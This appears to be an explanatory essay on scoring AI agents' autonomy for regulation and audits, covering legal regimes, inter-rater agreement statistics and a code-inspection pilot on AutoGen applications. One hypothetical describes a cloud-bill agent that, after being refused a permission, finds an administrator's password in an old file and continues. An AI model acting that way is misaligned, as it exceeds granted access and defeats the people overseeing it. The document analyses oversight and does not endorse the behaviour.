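# Do auditors agree when they score how agentic an AI system is?

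## What assessors would score, and why the law might rely on it

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a user and carries out a series of actions towards it with little human involvement. Most current agents connect a large language model to outside tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company database. The model breaks the goal into steps, calls the tools, reads the results and adjusts its plan. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent products of this kind, including chat assistants that can act on websites, browsers that fill in forms and place orders, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

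Researchers have never agreed on what separates agents from ordinary software, and much recent work treats the difference as one of degree. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system shows the characteristics of an agent, and avoids "agency" because of its philosophical and moral associations.

### The properties

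Both editions of the AI Agent Index draw on *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which lists four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination. A system can have each to a greater or lesser degree. Underspecification is being able to reach a goal without concrete instructions on how. Directness of impact is affecting the world with no human mediating or stepping in. Goal-directedness is behaving as if designed to achieve one particular, quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

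Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a literature review. A person with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system is given only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer needs to say which papers are relevant and may no longer be able to.

Goal-directedness and long-term planning both show only over time, in whether a system keeps working towards one goal through many steps, obstacles and interruptions. A single term, goal persistence, can cover both. Using one term hides a difference, since a thermostat can maintain a set temperature for years without planning, but an assessor watching a system from outside will often struggle to tell the two apart.

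The legal definitions discussed below use the word "autonomy", which fits this list only roughly. Chan and colleagues consider it closest to directness of impact, with some overlap with the other items. In their view, factory robots have autonomy without agency, because they run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them.

### An agent with the billing account

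Suppose a company gives an agent a login to its cloud billing account that lets it change plans, cancel services and close projects. The company's only instruction is "cut our cloud bill". A simple scale for this case might look like this.

| Property | Low (1) | Middle (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The agent can do the job only if staff list the services to cancel | Staff name the kinds of saving to look for, and the agent finds the instances | The agent needs nothing beyond the four words and works out where the money goes |
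| Goal persistence | It analyses this month's bill once and stops | It works through a plan for an afternoon, retries failed steps, and stops when the session ends | It watches the bill for months, resumes after restarts, and looks for another route when something blocks it |
| Directness of impact | It writes recommendations, and an employee makes every change | It makes small changes itself and waits for approval of large ones | It cancels and closes whatever it selects, and nobody approves anything |

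An agent can score high on some properties and low on others. It could find every saving unaided, watch the bill all year and still leave each cancellation to an employee, which would give it 3, 3 and 1. Directness is also separate from severity. An agent that cancels a forgotten test service without asking acts just as directly as one that cancels the customer database without asking, though only the second stops the company from operating for a day.

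### Where two careful assessors part

Two people could study this table closely and still return different scores, because it leaves open what they are to look at.

Assessors could score the model, the application or a single deployment. The language model inside the agent only produces text and cannot cancel anything by itself, so its directness is low. The vendor's application can cancel services but asks for approval unless the customer turns that setting off, which suggests a middle score. An engineer at one customer turned it off in March, so that deployment scores high. Published work does not settle which of the three to score. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU law treats a general-purpose model and the system built on it as two regulated objects with separate duties. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues,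 2025) listed systems, not bare models, but put all releases and configurations of a system under one entry.

A single product can span several levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues rated products on the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), where the user directs everything at level 1 and can only watch or hit an emergency stop at level 5. They placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. They placed HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, at levels 1 to 3 while a customer was designing an agent and at level 5 once that agent ran on automatic triggers. Bent similarly argues that two systems with much the same architecture can fall on different sides of the line between agent and non-agent because of details of implementation and deployment.

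Assessors also diverge because they use different evidence. Suppose the vendor promises in its manual that a person approves every change. An assessor who works from documents gives directness a 1. An assessor who reads the code finds that the approval step applies only above $500, and gives a 2. A third opens one customer's logs, finds 400 changes last quarter, all below $500 and none seen by an employee, and gives a 3. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and ran no experiments; for 227 of their 1,350 fields they found nothing. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check that takes little effort, but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact.

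Assessors can also differ over whether to score what a system usually does or the most it might do. Suppose the cloud-bill agent stops when it is refused a permission on 98 days out of 100, but on the other two finds an administrator's password in an old file and carries on. Its typical goal persistence is moderate, and its worst case is high. The existing schemes lean towards scoring the most a system might do. Staufer and colleagues scored the most capable version of each platform's agents that a customer could readily configure, and Feng and colleagues want to certify a maximum level.

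A regulator could settle all of these choices in advance with a few sentences of instructions. Assessors would still disagree on some questions of judgement, such as whether an agent that retries twice and then emails an engineer is persistent enough for a 3.

### Tools for narrowing the gap, and what agreement leaves out

The table above is a crude rubric, a written scale that describes what each score on each property means. People who design scoring systems usually supplement a rubric with other aids. One is a calibration session, in which raters score the same practice items, compare results and agree on how to read the rubric. Designers may also provide anchoring examples, which are described cases with their correct scores that raters use as reference points. Bent, for example, offers a standard robot vacuum cleaner as a case of intermediate autonomy with only threshold-level goal-directed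 behaviour. A third aid is a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions whose answers lead to a class.

The two agent indexes used versions of these. Casper and colleagues decided which systems to include with a decision graph based on Chan's four characteristics, although its last node let them admit a system at their own discretion. Staufer and colleagues developed their protocols through calibration exercises, had a second annotator review every entry, and reported discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (under 3%). That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of agreement on agenticness, because many of the fields record facts such as price or release date, and checking a colleague's entry is an easier test than scoring the same product from scratch.

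Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent raters' scores of the same items match, and several coefficients correct it for matches due to chance. Validity is whether a score measures the property it names. Assessors can agree on a score that isn't valid. For example, two assessors who trust the vendor's manual will both score the cloud-bill agent low on directness, and both are wrong, as the logs show. Disagreement does count against validity, because when two assessors give the same deployment different scores on the same property, at least one is mistaken.

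Some legal scholars question whether autonomy comes in degrees that assessors could score correctly. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to the phrase "levels of autonomy" in EU law, arguing that agentic autonomy, in computer science, means that an agent runs in a loop and uses its tools to generate paths that nobody programmed, which is not a matter of level. This seems a fair objection to scoring all of a system's behaviour with a single number. It applies less to directness of impact, because the share of actions that a human must approve can clearly go up or down, and vendors already sell this as a setting.

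### When a score triggers duties

A disputed score matters little in a research catalogue, but it matters more if a statute adds up the three scores and requires, say, an annual audit from a total of 7. If the cloud-bill agent gets a 3 for underspecification and a 2 for persistence, the assessor with the manual reaches a total of 6, and no audit is required. The assessor with the code reaches 7 and the assessor with the logs reaches 8, and under either total the company must have an audit.

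Companies that run the same agent in the same way would then carry different burdens depending on who assessed them, which is hard to reconcile with equal treatment. A vendor could not predict before launch whether a new feature would trigger the duty. On appeal, a company could hire its own assessor, who might score the same evidence a 6, and the regulator would have to explain why its own assessor's 7 deserves more weight. If trained assessors nearly always reach the same total, the regulator can point to that agreement to defend its score.

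How much agreement such a law needs depends on how close systems score to the cut-off, the score at which the duty begins. A one-point difference between assessors can change whether the duty applies to a system that scores 6 or 7, but not to one that scores 3 or 9. A high average rate of agreement could therefore hide poor agreement near the cut-off.

### What the law attaches duties to now

It appears that no law in force by December 2026 will tie a duty to a graded score of how agentic a system is. The EU AI Act uses similar language in Article 3(1), which defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Nannini and colleagues read the phrase as covering everything from agents that need confirmation for each action to fully autonomous ones. But the phrase only helps to decide what counts as an AI system, and the Act neither sets levels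 of autonomy nor defines "agent".

Duties under the Act depend on other facts. For an agent, Nannini and colleagues identify these as the domain in which it works, the type of external action it takes and the people whose rights it affects. By their account, an agent that only ranks job applicants falls in the high-risk class, which carries heavier duties, while the cloud-bill agent probably stays outside it however freely it acts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise finds that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, and that providers of the underlying models have further duties where those models present systemic risk. One test for systemic risk is numerical, but it measures whether training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The nearest thing to a graded assessment is a draft European standard on risk management, which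 would require providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they identify its risks, though this falls well short of scoring it.

American law has taken a similar course. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have, with their affiliates, over $500 million in annual revenue. The Act does include something like directness of impact. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, where the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This is a yes-or-no condition in a description of harm, so an assessor would not have to place the system on a scale.

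### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues have proposed a scheme that does depend on a graded finding. Its five levels are named after the user's role, from operator at level 1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at level 5. An autonomy certificate would be a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment.

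To obtain one, the developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The third party might be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It would run private evaluations, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised submission. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. If the company in the example also let its agent sign contracts with cloud providers, the developer would have to apply again, though perhaps through a quicker procedure.

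Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user offers the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approvals, then the kind typical of level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the record of that help determines its level.

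This procedure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, yet the procedure would give an agent a lower level for failing without help. A cloud-bill agent that never asks anyone and cancels the wrong services could therefore score below level 5. Evaluators who followed the steps might well agree on that level and still be wrong. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as an early idea and report no trial of it. The scheme also covers only one of the properties at issue, roughly directness of impact.

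### A profession of AI auditors

Legislators have begun to require auditors who might score how agentic an AI system is, although there is no score for them to apply yet. The Illinois Act requires each large frontier developer to retain an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law firm Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), says this requirement is unique to Illinois but the statute otherwise generally follows the California and New York regimes. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies affected.

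The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The report must describe the method and the information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it.

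California followed in September 2026 with AB 1405. According to the bill summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires an independent third party to perform. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and give the client a signed statement that they followed the law's rules. The agency can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the registry.

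These rules deal mainly with who the auditor is and who pays. The Illinois Act does not require two auditors to examine the same developer, or to show that they would reach the same finding. Yet auditors could easily disagree on its central question, whether a developer has "substantially complied". The developer also chooses the auditor, so if some firms are consistently more lenient, a developer could pick one of them without breaking the independence rules.

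## How agreement between raters is measured

A regulator can test whether two auditors would reach the same finding by having them score the same systems independently and counting how often their scores match. The percentage of scores that match is called percentage agreement. If two auditors judge whether each of 100 systems falls above or below a cut-off, and they give the same answer for 90 of them, their agreement is 90%.

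Some of those matches happen by chance. Two raters who tossed a coin for each system would agree on about 50 of the 100, and raters who both tended to answer "above" would agree by chance even more often. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate that two raters who each say yes 90% of the time, independently of each other, will agree on 82% of items, both saying yes on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both saying no on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 80% is therefore well above chance when each rater's answers divide evenly, but no better than chance when each gives the same answer 90% of the time.

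Statisticians can't tell which matches between raters happened by chance, so they estimate how much agreement chance would produce overall and correct for it. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, gives the example of 223 psychiatric patients who each received a routine diagnosis from a clinic and a second one under strict research criteria. The diagnoses matched for 131 patients, or 58.7%. Some of these matches were presumably accidental, but the counts do not show which.

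### Kappa and its relatives

The most widely used correction is the kappa coefficient that Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each gave each score as often as they actually did, but without regard to which system they were scoring. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond this level by the most they could have achieved beyond it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

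In Gwet's worked example, rater A puts 55 of 100 items in the first of two categories and rater B puts 40 there. By chance, both would choose the first category for 22% of items (0.55 × 0.40) and the second for 27% (0.45 × 0.60), for an expected agreement of 49%. They actually agree on 75 items, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.51. Of the 25 disagreements, 20 are items that A put in the first category and B in the second. Kappa does not show this imbalance, which matters when training raters because a consistent difference in strictness is probably easier to correct than scattered errors.

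Plain kappa also treats a 1 against a 3 as no worse than a 2 against a 3. Weighted kappa, which is meant for ordered scales, penalises larger gaps more heavily. With the common quadratic weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Suppose two assessors score 100 systems from 1 to 3 on directness of impact, each gives thirty 1s, forty 2s and thirty 3s, and they agree on 80 systems. Plain kappa is 0.70 however far apart their scores are on the other 20. Weighted kappa is 0.83 if all 20 are one-point gaps and 0.33 if all 20 are two-point gaps. With weights proportional to the gap, the figures would be 0.76 and 0.52, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the weights.

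Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to three or more raters, which agent assessments may need. In one pilot, three researchers scored ten agent applications by examining the applications' code. Fleiss' kappa counts the pairs of raters who agree on each system. If two of three raters say "above" and the third says "below", one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that system is one-third. It estimates the agreement expected by chance from how often the raters as a group used each score.

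Pooling raters in this way can hide weak agreement between two of them. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three annotators judged whether articles were valid cases of economic policy uncertainty, and each pair had 40 articles in common. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 overall, but Cohen's kappa was 0.90 for the second and third annotators and only 0.47 for the first and second. If these were audit firms, a company's result would depend a good deal on which two assessed it.

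Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these coefficients. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha can be calculated for any number of raters and any type of scale, even when some scores are missing. In one example, four observers score 12 items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 scores missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated only as labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if the steps between them are treated as equal. Being able to calculate alpha with missing scores could be useful in audits, where a vendor may open its logs to one assessor and not to another. Alpha is also low when raters agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. In another example, two observers answer ten yes-or-no items and match on six, which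 gives an alpha of 0.095.

For numerical scores, such as a total across several properties, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and error)

The intraclass correlation coefficient comes in several versions. If one assessor always scores systems one point higher than a colleague does, versions that measure consistency ignore the difference, while versions that measure absolute agreement count it as disagreement. Only the absolute-agreement versions are useful for a law with a fixed cut-off, because the extra point can push a system over it.

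Like kappa, the intraclass correlation can vary widely between pairs of raters who use the same form. *Interrater reliability in the assessment of physiotherapy students* reports values for one overall rating ranging from 0.01 for one pair of examiners to 0.76 for another.

### When nearly every system gets the same score

Kappa can fall sharply while percentage agreement stays the same. For example, two assessors might judge two sets of 100 systems against a cut-off. In each set, they disagree on ten systems, and each assessor is stricter on five of those, so neither is stricter overall.

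| | Evenly divided set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say above | 45 | 85 |
| Both say below | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement, for kappa | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Expected agreement, for AC1 | 50% | 18% |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In the lopsided set, each assessor says "above" 90 times, so chance alone would give 82% agreement. The assessors exceeded that by 8 of a possible 18 percentage points, so kappa is 0.44. This drop in kappa at the same raw agreement is called the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox.

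Gwet designed the AC1 coefficient to avoid that problem. AC1 has the same form as kappa but defines chance agreement differently, using a model that *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls "occasional guessing". The model assumes that raters always score easy cases correctly and guess on hard ones, so they agree on half of the hard cases by luck. Nobody can observe which cases are hard, so Gwet estimated their share from how evenly the scores divide. If p is the average share of systems that the two raters put above the cut-off, the agreement expected by chance is 2p(1 − p). An even division gives 50%, the same as for kappa. A 90–10 division gives 18%, because Gwet took an uneven division as a sign that the raters seldom guessed.

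Kappa's fall in the lopsided set reflects a real drop in agreement about which systems are below the cut-off. When one assessor says "below", the other agrees 45 times out of 50 in the evenly divided set but only 5 times out of 10 in the lopsided set. If systems below the cut-off are exempt from a duty, a company whose system is in the lopsided set and has been exempted by one assessor would have only an even chance of the same result from the other.

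A large study of scientific reviewing shows the effect. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms independently. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct for 84.7% of 568 criticisms written by human reviewers. Kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.81.

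The scientists judged most criticisms to be correct, and the kappa implies that chance would have produced about 83% agreement. If both scientists in a pair used "incorrect" equally often, then when one called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about one time in five. For criticisms written by AI reviewers, raw agreement was just three points higher, at 87.6%, and AC1 rose only slightly, to 0.84, but kappa rose to 0.47. Under the same assumption, when one scientist called an AI reviewer's criticism incorrect, the other did so slightly more than half the time, a real difference that kappa reflected much more than AC1 did.

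Kim and colleagues nevertheless use AC1 as their main coefficient and describe agreement on correctness as almost perfect. They held no training or calibration session, so the low kappa is not evidence of how closely prepared raters can agree.

In the extreme case, one rater gives every item the same answer. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media commentary about AI harms and had two annotators check samples of its data. Kappa was 0.000 on the subsets where one annotator's answers never varied. The formula guarantees this, because someone who always says "yes" agrees with a colleague exactly as often as chance predicts. The paper relies instead on the high AC1 and raw agreement, but we cannot tell from such data whether the annotator would have recognised a "no".

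### The dispute over which coefficient is right

The same scores can show more or less agreement depending on which coefficient is used. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, computed 20 coefficients on four data sets and got very different values for the same data. Kappa and alpha remain dominant, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), though complaints about their paradoxes have grown since 2013. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, helped make AC1 popular. It studied personality-disorder diagnoses in 67 patients.

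Gwet objects to how Cohen's kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance. The formula gives the agreement of two raters whose answers are unrelated, but two competent raters give closely related answers because they are looking at the same systems. In Gwet's view, the formula therefore does not describe anything that happened during the rating, and it may subtract far more chance agreement than there was.

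An experiment by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, supports this view. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were right. They estimated lucky agreement as twice the number of matches on a wrong answer, reasoning that guessers match on right and wrong answers about equally often. From 9,950 pairs of ratings they assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. True reliability, defined as observed agreement minus lucky agreement, averaged 0.56, compared with estimates of 0.60 from AC1, 0.69 from percentage agreement and 0.24 from kappa. In sessions with a 99–1 split between categories, kappa averaged 0.04, although true reliability was still 0.56.

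Vach and Gerke argue against AC1 because 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters with the same habits disagree, and they find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement. For the same observed agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the scores become more lopsided, even though lopsided scores make chance agreement more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each say yes to 90 of 100 items and no to 10, but never say no to the same item. Their agreement is 80%, the lowest possible with those habits. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

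*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes Gwet's model of how raters guess as more realistic than Cohen's, but argues that his method of estimating the coefficient from data is biased.

This disagreement seems to be largely about what the coefficient is for. Zhao and colleagues tested how well each coefficient recovers agreement that did not come from guessing. Two raters who honestly and correctly give the same answer to 99 items out of 100 do very well by that standard. Krippendorff is concerned with whether observers can tell items apart, and on his account alpha falls to zero when they cannot. A statutory cut-off is meant to distinguish systems, so kappa or alpha suits it better, and a regulator should worry if AC1 is high but kappa is near zero.

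Kappa is also of little help on a very lopsided sample, because it then depends on a handful of rare cases. A better test would include enough systems in both categories. Published studies increasingly report several coefficients together. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) and *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* both report kappa, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that fixes expected agreement at 50% for two categories and so depends only on raw agreement. PABAK would be 0.80 for both sets in the table above. Publishing the full counts is better still, because readers can then calculate all of these figures and see which answers the raters disputed.

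### What counts as good agreement

Researchers commonly translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Krippendorff's benchmarks for alpha are stricter. He says researchers should normally require at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

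These labels are research conventions, not legal standards, and they vary by field. The physiotherapy study called an intraclass correlation of 0.56 "fair" and one of 0.76 "excellent", which Landis and Koch would call "moderate" and "substantial". *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in milk teeth, warns that agreement considered good in psychology or sociology might be unacceptable in medical or forensic work. An audit that can impose costs on a company is probably closer to forensic work than to psychology or sociology.

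Applying the labels to AC1 is a further problem because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data. Vach and Gerke say researchers should not do this, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also advises against it. Kim and colleagues got "almost perfect" by applying the labels to AC1, but their kappa of 0.12 would be "slight" on the same scale.

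A label can also make a small study look more certain than it is. The weakest pair in the Polish study had a kappa of 0.47, which is "moderate". But with only 40 shared articles, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". A regulator who relied on such a threshold would need many more than 40 systems, and would have to decide whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must pass it.

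### What a cut-off adds

All of these coefficients measure agreement across a whole set of systems, but a company that has just received a score wants to know whether a second assessor would have put its own system on the same side of the cut-off.

One idealised case has a simple answer. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the cut-off is at the median, so half the systems score above it. Two independent assessors then land on opposite sides with this probability:

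probability of a split = arccos(r) / π

Here r is the intraclass correlation, and arccos(r) is the angle whose cosine is r. If each system is a point in a round cloud, each assessor's cut-off is a straight line through the centre, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(r). The assessors disagree about the systems in the two wedges between the lines, which narrow as r increases.

When two assessors' scores correlate at r = 0.5, the assessors reach opposite results on 33% of systems. At 0.8 they do so on 20%. At 0.9, a correlation most researchers would be delighted to report, they still do so on 14%, which means a second assessor would reverse the result for about one company in seven.

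Averaging several assessors helps, though slowly. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

r for the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If individual raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the average scores of two three-rater panels correlate at 0.75, and the panels still disagree on 23% of systems. Reducing that to 14% would take nine raters per panel. Averaging cancels only the errors that raters make independently, so a shared error, such as trusting an inaccurate manual, remains.

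Moving the cut-off away from the median lowers the overall rate of splits, because fewer systems score close to the cut-off. But it can make a split more likely for companies whose systems are placed above it. If a duty applies only to the top-scoring tenth of systems and r is 0.8, two assessors split on about 9% of all systems, compared with 20% when the cut-off is at the median. Of the systems that one assessor places above the cut-off, however, the other would place about 44% below it.

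In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested how well reviewers agree by sending roughly a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. According to figures cited by Kim and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The reviewers were judging research quality without a detailed rubric, so a well-designed audit might produce more agreement. Still, they disagreed this often despite being trained and knowing the field.

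### Why systems near the line fare worst

Suppose that two assessors score a system, and each one's total differs from the true total by a random error with a standard deviation of half a point, which means that about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than half a point. If the true total is two points from the cut-off, the assessors almost never land on opposite sides of it, because errors that large are very rare. They split about 4% of the time when the true total is one point away, and about 27% of the time when it is half a point away. If the true total is exactly at the cut-off, each assessor is equally likely to land on either side, so they split half the time.

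The overall coefficient can be high despite all of this, because it depends on which systems are in the test as well as on the assessors. Suppose the same assessors, with the same half-point errors, score a group of broadly similar agents whose true totals also have a standard deviation of half a point. The two variances are equal, so the intraclass correlation is 0.5. If plain chatbots and agents that run unattended for months are then added, so that the standard deviation of the true totals grows to a point and a half, the correlation rises to 0.9. The assessors are no more accurate than before, and they still split half the time on a system at the cut-off.

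## Three researchers score ten agent applications from their code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of whether people can agree on how autonomous an agent is. Three researchers scored ten applications on five attributes by reading the source code, without running the applications.

The authors call this method code inspection and present it as a complement to run-time tests, in which evaluators watch an agent at work. Reading code costs less, and the agent can't do any damage during the assessment because nobody runs it. Assessors can also inspect the code before release and repeat the inspection for many versions. But code inspection misses behaviour that emerges only in use, how an agent adjusts to its users, and how its actions affect its surroundings over time.

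The raters scored each application from its orchestration code, the software that passes inputs to a language model and turns the model's outputs into actions. They did not assess the model, so an application would keep the same score if its developer replaced a weak model with a much stronger one.

### Settings as scoring rules

All ten applications use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents. Five were the most popular projects that depend on AutoGen, and the authors chose the other five because they considered them significant for other reasons. Because the applications share a framework, raters can look for the same settings in each.

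The rubric has three levels for each attribute. The first two attributes in the table concern an application's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preconfigured tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A protective container around the agent | Access to both the internet and the host machine |
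| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed way | Interaction is flexible but finite | Interaction has no limit |
| Human-in-the-loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Cihon and colleagues also listed code flags, which are settings or terms that indicate a level of autonomy. For human-in-the-loop, the flag is `human_input_mode`. `ALWAYS` indicates lower autonomy, `NEVER` indicates higher autonomy, and `TERMINATE` or a mix of values indicates a level in between.

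For environment, raters check two settings. `use_docker` controls whether code runs inside a Docker container, which isolates it to protect the rest of the machine, and `browser_config` controls whether the agent has a web browser. An application gets the higher score if Docker is off, the middle score if Docker is on and the agent has a browser, and the lower score if Docker is on and the agent has no browser.

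For actions, the flag is `code_execution_config`. An application scores higher unless this flag is set to False, so one that doesn't mention it gets the top score. Observability has no single flag, so raters search the code for terms such as "log" and "display".

Flags like these let raters look some things up instead of judging them, which should help them agree. But a flag may not match the property it stands for. An agent that runs code in a container without a browser would score lower on environment, at a level the rubric describes as having limits on internet access. Yet according to the paper, a Docker container can reach the internet by default.

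### The published results

Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 across all scores, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. By attribute, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

Cihon and colleagues offer a reason for each of the three weaker results. On actions, AutoGen's own settings don't determine what an agent can do, because developers can let it act through custom tools or other frameworks. On observability, raters found it hard to separate logs that help a developer from information that actually tells a user what the agent is doing. On environment, an agent in a constrained setting may still get wider access by calling other systems.

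The researchers also raise a problem with human-in-the-loop that better agreement would not solve. One agent might ask for approval only after trying several ways to retrieve information, while another asks after every mouse click. The researchers doubt that these two agents can be ranked without knowing what kinds of action need approval.

The paper states that no system scored "lower" on observability, but its results list five that did. "Lower" is probably a mistake for "higher", the level for systems with no logs. No system scored at that level, which fits the paper's explanation that open-source developers care about transparency and tend to keep logs.

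### The same raw agreement, but different kappas

A public spreadsheet contains three reviewers' scores for the same ten applications and five attributes. Its Fleiss' kappas match the published ones to two decimal places, both overall and for every attribute, so it is almost certainly the pilot's rating sheet. The individual scores can be used to calculate figures that are not in the paper.

| Attribute | Unanimous applications, out of 10 | Raw agreement | Expected agreement, for kappa | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
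|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 7 | 80% | 71% | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Environment | 7 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Orchestration | 7 | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 8 | 87% | 62% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Observability | 5 | 67% | 38% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The raters agreed equally often on actions, which has the lowest kappa, and orchestration, which has the highest. For each, they were unanimous on seven applications and split two to one on the other three. A two-to-one split counts as one-third agreement, so raw agreement is (7 + 3 × 1/3) / 10, or 80%.

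The kappas differ because the scores are distributed differently. For actions, 25 of the 30 individual scores are high, 4 are middle and 1 is low. For orchestration, 9 are high, 16 are middle and 5 are low. Expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares:

actions: (25/30)² + (4/30)² + (1/30)² = 0.713

orchestration: (9/30)² + (16/30)² + (5/30)² = 0.402

The two kappas follow from these:

actions: (0.80 − 0.713) / (1 − 0.713) = 0.30

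orchestration: (0.80 − 0.402) / (1 − 0.402) = 0.67

This is the prevalence effect, and AC1 reverses the order. With three levels, AC1 takes chance agreement to be one minus the sum of the squared shares, divided by two. That gives 0.143 for actions and 0.299 for orchestration:

actions: (0.80 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) = 0.77

orchestration: (0.80 − 0.299) / (1 − 0.299) = 0.71

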